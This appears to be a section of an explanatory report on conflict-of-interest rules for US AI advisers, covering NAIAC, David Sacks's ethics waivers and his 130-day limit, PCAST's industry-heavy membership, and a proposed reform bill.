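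Getting appointed is much harder. The charter requires members to be "eminent in their fields", and the appointees fit that description. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) lists chief executives, corporate vice presidents and a professor with a named chair among the members. A U.S. Department of Commerce press release lists four later appointees: a former U.S. chief technology officer, a former acting head of the federal personnel office, a university's chief operating officer and a think-tank executive who had worked in government affairs at Walmart. A researcher five years out of graduate school would have had little chance, even when the committee was busy.

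The work goes well beyond the two meetings a year in the charter. NIST doesn't estimate how much time NAIAC members spend, but it does for some of its other boards. Its information security board usually meets four times a year for two or three days, and NIST wants members to spend at least two more days on board work between meetings, or roughly 16 to 20 days a year in total. In its second year, NAIAC held public sessions almost monthly and had five working groups. A member who attended 12 sessions and joined a one-hour working group call every week, on days without a session, would reach 64 days if NIST counted each of those days. Stricter limits apply after 60 days.

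Members can still speak in public, but if they mention their membership in a personal statement, they must include a disclaimer that the views are their own and not those of the committee, NIST, the President or a long list of departments. Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, a joint statement that several members published from the Year 1 report, opens with this disclaimer. The rule is a small burden for an academic but matters more to someone who hoped to use the title to add weight to an argument.

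There is little evidence that membership led to better jobs or to posts in government. The appointments suggest that it was mostly government experience that led to membership, since two of the four later members had already held senior federal positions. Former members of other committees who spoke to NPR talked about the value of the work itself. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, an astrophysicist, said that NASA had sometimes ignored her committee's advice but that it was still important to have it on record. A member of NAIAC could reasonably expect useful contacts, some understanding of how agencies work and an entry on a CV. Those benefits are most useful to people early in their careers, who are the least likely to be chosen.

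Such a person may be better suited to a less visible role, as a subject-matter expert appointed by the director of NIST to help the committee with particular issues. The charter allows these appointments under the same law that agencies use to hire consultants. It does not require the experts to be eminent, and its ban on pay covers only members. But the experts cannot vote or take part in the committee's deliberations. They would also have little to do while the committee is inactive, so consulting for an agency with a current problem to solve is more realistic.

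Consultants who keep a job at an AI company face a stricter conflict-of-interest rule than committee members do, because they cannot use either the committee members' exemption for outside jobs or the waiver that is easier to get. A consultant from an AI company would probably need the harder waiver to help write a testing rule for AI developers.

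## Industry advisers at the White House and their conflicts of interest

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2021. Congress had set up the commission to advise it and the President on AI and defense. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies during those years. He had to report his holdings to ethics officials, but the public could not see them. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, called the investments a conflict of interest, though he accepted that they were technically legal. A spokesperson for Schmidt replied that Schmidt had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any.

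A similar dispute arose in 2025 over David Sacks, who advised President Trump directly.

### David Sacks's appointment and investments

In December 2024 Trump announced that Sacks, a venture capitalist and one of his main fundraisers in Silicon Valley, would guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency. He would also lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), according to Fortune (2024). Sacks wanted to remain a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded. In a May 2025 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that the job had shrunk because he would neither divest from Craft nor become a full-time employee. Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of the roughly 260 weekdays in a year is 130, the limit for an SGE.

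Sacks took the job as an unpaid SGE and began around January 20, 2025. By March, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, including at least $85 million of his own. Weiss (2025) reported that they had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and that Sacks had held shares in Coinbase and Robinhood. Through Craft, he kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. He also kept interests in funds that held digital assets or might buy them later.

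White House counsel David Warrington signed a waiver for these remaining interests on March 5. The waiver, as quoted by The Lever, covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Sacks could therefore help write rules for crypto companies as a class, even if the rules raised the value of his own stakes. The Lever calls this a "blanket" waiver, which is fair for regulation, but the wording does not cover a contract, lawsuit or investigation involving a named company.

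Warrington used the waiver open to any employee. He acknowledged that Sacks could influence the value of his own investments, but judged the private crypto stakes "not so substantial" as to matter because they made up less than 3.8 percent of Sacks's investment assets.

The percentage doesn't show how much money was involved. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), which carries an NPR report, describes Sacks as a billionaire. If he had $1 billion in investment assets, 3.8 percent would be $38 million. The usual exemption for general rules covers only listed shares worth up to $50,000. The law allowed Warrington to weigh the stakes against Sacks's total wealth, but a billionaire may still care about $38 million. Warren complained that nobody outside the government could check the figures, because Sacks's financial disclosure was not public.

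A second waiver covered AI. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates it to March as well, but the White House apparently did not post it online until June. That month, Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in leading AI companies and large data center operators, including xAI and Meta. The White House again said his remaining holdings were not substantial enough to influence his work.

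The Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's disclosures, at least 449 of them in AI and 20 in crypto, according to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government. NPR found that he and Craft had kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. These counts show how many companies could gain from a friendly AI policy, but not how much Sacks himself could, since hundreds of small stakes might be worth less than the few large ones he sold.

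### Critics and defenders

The Times investigation led to a public argument in December 2025. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the documents were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous or objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance.

Sacks responded on *All-In*, the podcast he continued to co-host while in government. He said he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars in promising companies and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said OGE had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Dozens of friends in the technology industry defended him online, including Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff. Sacks hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times, which stood by its reporting.

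Sacks's claim about the cost is plausible. Federal tax law lets regular employees defer capital gains tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict, but SGEs cannot. His claim about OGE is weaker. He would not have needed waivers if he had had no conflicts. OGE only gives advice on waivers, and Warrington's memo emphasized that the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had also fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver.

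Clark's comparison with a pardon goes too far, since Congress created waivers to let officials work on matters despite financial conflicts, and they cover only the interests they describe. Her complaint about objectivity is harder to answer, because the President wanted Sacks in the job and the President's own lawyer decided whether Sacks's investments were a problem.

None of this shows that Sacks's holdings changed his advice. In the same month, Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure. Sacks may simply have agreed with them, but outsiders cannot tell sincere advice from self-interested advice, which is partly why conflict-of-interest rules exist. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, opposed the policy but told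 NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts.

### How 130 days lasted 14 months

In September 2025, Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on May 29 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on July 25 if he had worked every business day (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Craft had told reporters that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the 130-day limit. The White House said it counted only the days on which he did government work.

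The lawmakers asked for a list of those days and the name of the person counting them. They also asked whether he answered government emails or took meetings while in California. That work could add to the total, because under OGE's guidance any day with more than trivial government work counts, wherever the adviser is. If he spent half the week in Washington and took one substantial call from home on each of the other days, the full week could count.

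Working more than 130 days would have had less legal effect than the lawmakers implied. The limit applies to the number of days estimated at appointment, so Sacks would have remained an SGE for the rest of that year.

Sacks left the post in March 2026 and told Bloomberg that he had "used up" his time, according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. An administration official confirmed the departure to Mitchell (2026), whose article *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* notes that Sacks had not served the 130 days consecutively.

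He had held the role for about 61 weeks. Over that time, 130 days averages slightly more than two days a week, which is possible alongside a job at an investment firm. At the half-time pace he had promised, he would have worked about 154 days.

But the legal limit applies to each 365-day period, not to an adviser's whole appointment. If Sacks had worked exactly 130 days since January 2025, his days from the first two months would no longer have counted toward the limit by the time he left, so he would have had days left. He may have treated 130 as the total for his whole appointment, or he may have worked more than 130 days. The limit did not by itself force him to leave, because the White House could have made a new estimate in January 2026 and kept him on.

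The public record includes his start and departure dates, the waivers and the statements above, but not a count of his days, his appointment papers or any new estimate for 2026. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether he complied with the limit.

### PCAST's members

Sacks moved to a role on PCAST that Trump had planned for him from the start. Trump's order of January 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), allows the council up to 24 members, who receive travel expenses but no pay. The council then had no publicly known members for more than a year.

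Twenty-five House Democrats wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, in February 2026 to ask for the council's membership, plans, achievements and meeting schedule (Office of Representative Foushee, 2026). The lawmakers could find no recent public record of the council's work, and the administration had left the council out of its summary of scientific achievements in 2025.

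Trump named the first 13 members on March 25. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists them:

- **AI, internet and software companies:** Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle.
- **Chips and computers:** Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies.
- **Energy:** Jacob DeWitte of the nuclear company Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems.
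- **Investors and founders:** Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded Coinbase, and David Friedberg, who founded an agricultural technology company.
- **Universities:** John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Friedberg also co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks, as FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* pointed out.

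Earlier councils had many more academics. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counts 7 among 13 members in Trump's first term and 19 among 28 under President Biden. Taylor counts 8 out of 15 for Trump's first term, which is still far more than the current council's one in 13. Earlier presidents' industry picks were mostly chief technology officers and heads of research, and only two members of Trump's first council were chief executives. The White House said in March that it would appoint more people soon, but even if all 11 remaining seats went to academics, they would make up only half of the council.

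### Are PCAST's members government employees?

Neither the executive order nor press coverage of the appointments makes clear whether PCAST's members are SGEs. The order describes them as "distinguished individuals and representatives" from outside the government, which could fit either SGEs or representative members. It pays their travel under the rules for people "serving intermittently in the government service", which suggests SGE status but does not establish it. These sources also do not mention any financial disclosures or waivers for the members.

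Whether an adviser is an SGE or an industry representative matters a great deal for people this wealthy. As an unpaid SGE, Zuckerberg would probably file a confidential disclosure. He could discuss a broad national science strategy, but because of his Meta shares, he would need a waiver to work on a rule for the few companies that build the most advanced AI models. As an industry representative, he would not have to disclose anything or stay out of any discussion.

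Sacks's position is even less clear, because the order gives one of the two co-chair seats to the "Special Advisor for AI & Crypto", the post he said he was leaving. Trump can change his own order, or Sacks may have kept the title, but the White House has not publicly explained the arrangement. The 130-day limit is probably not an obstacle, since a new appointment requires an estimate only of future days of work, and PCAST may need few. If he is an SGE and PCAST counts as a FACA committee, he could now qualify for the easier waiver available to committee members.

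Sacks told Bloomberg that as co-chair he could make recommendations on technologies beyond AI.

### The AI risk report

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026. Jay Clayton, the full-time director of national intelligence, chairs it, and three other officials help lead it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group agreed to commission a PCAST report on the risks of AI. The report is to cover cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure; biological threats and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

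The task force met again on November 12 and discussed how companies should report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). There was no public news of the PCAST report by early December. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported in March that the council's first recommendations were due within 90 days, but it is unclear whether the council delivered them.

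Time is short. The task force's 120 days run out on February 12, 2027, while PCAST expires on January 23 unless Trump extends it.

The section on model control will probably raise the most serious conflicts. Google and Meta develop advanced models, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that train them, and Andreessen's firm owns part of OpenAI. A recommendation to hold developers liable for what their models do could cost several members' companies a lot of money. On biosecurity, the problem is a lack of expertise. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March that the council had no biologists.

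PCAST's members may not write much of the report themselves. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at a federally funded research center in Washington largely prepare its reports, according to Scientific American. The co-chairs can also set up technical advisory groups, through which a biologist or AI safety researcher without a seat on the council might contribute.

### The case for and against industry advisers

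Advisers from industry know things that officials cannot easily learn. Huang and Su can explain how quickly chip production could grow, and Brin has worked on Google's models since he returned to the company in 2023. Officials who write rules without their advice may require tests that nobody can run, or regulate technology that is already outdated.

Officials also listen to these advisers. Deborah Stine, who worked on PCAST's staff under President Obama, said that a council in line with the president's priorities can have "direct access and influence at the highest levels". Sacks is the clearest example. His supporters credit him with helping bring about a major cryptocurrency law in 2025, and his opponents blame him for the order against state AI laws. The National AI Advisory Committee, with its academics, public meetings and shorter recommendations, has no comparable record of influence.

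Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that nearly every PCAST member has a direct financial stake in the policies the council will advise on. The Revolving Door Project argues that the council lets executives lobby the President without lobbyists. Under the policy in force since 2014, a registered lobbyist for Meta could not serve on a federal committee as an independent expert, but Meta's chief executive could.

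The members do have technical expertise, contrary to the group's claim. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in fields close to their companies' work. But the need for current knowledge better justifies appointing heads of research, as earlier presidents did, than appointing founders with billions of dollars in shares. The government can also question executives, or seat them openly as representatives of their industry, without presenting their advice as independent.

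The argument about access is less convincing for people who already have it. The Revolving Door Project itself recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Huang to call whenever he needed the President, and that Huang said the offer was genuine. Huang would have access to the administration without PCAST. If PCAST followed FACA's rules on openness, meeting in public and publishing its minutes, it would at least put some of that advice on the record, but its first year was not encouraging.

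### A bill to tighten the rules

Warren and Stansbury introduced the SGE Ethics Enforcement and Reform (SEER) Act in 2025. *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) explains how the bill would have applied to Sacks. The White House would have needed OGE's agreement before issuing his waivers. He would have had to stay out of more matters that affected his investments, and his financial disclosure would have been public. The bill might also have restricted his official contacts with agencies that regulate Craft or do business with it.

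Public disclosure would be the most useful of these changes, because outsiders could then judge whether 3.8 percent of a fortune is a small amount. OGE's agreement would be a real check only if its director could refuse the President without being fired. The sponsors' summary does not mention a public count of days worked, which they were asking Sacks to provide.

Both sponsors are Democrats, and they introduced the bill when Republicans controlled both chambers. There is no confirmed vote on it in either chamber. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.
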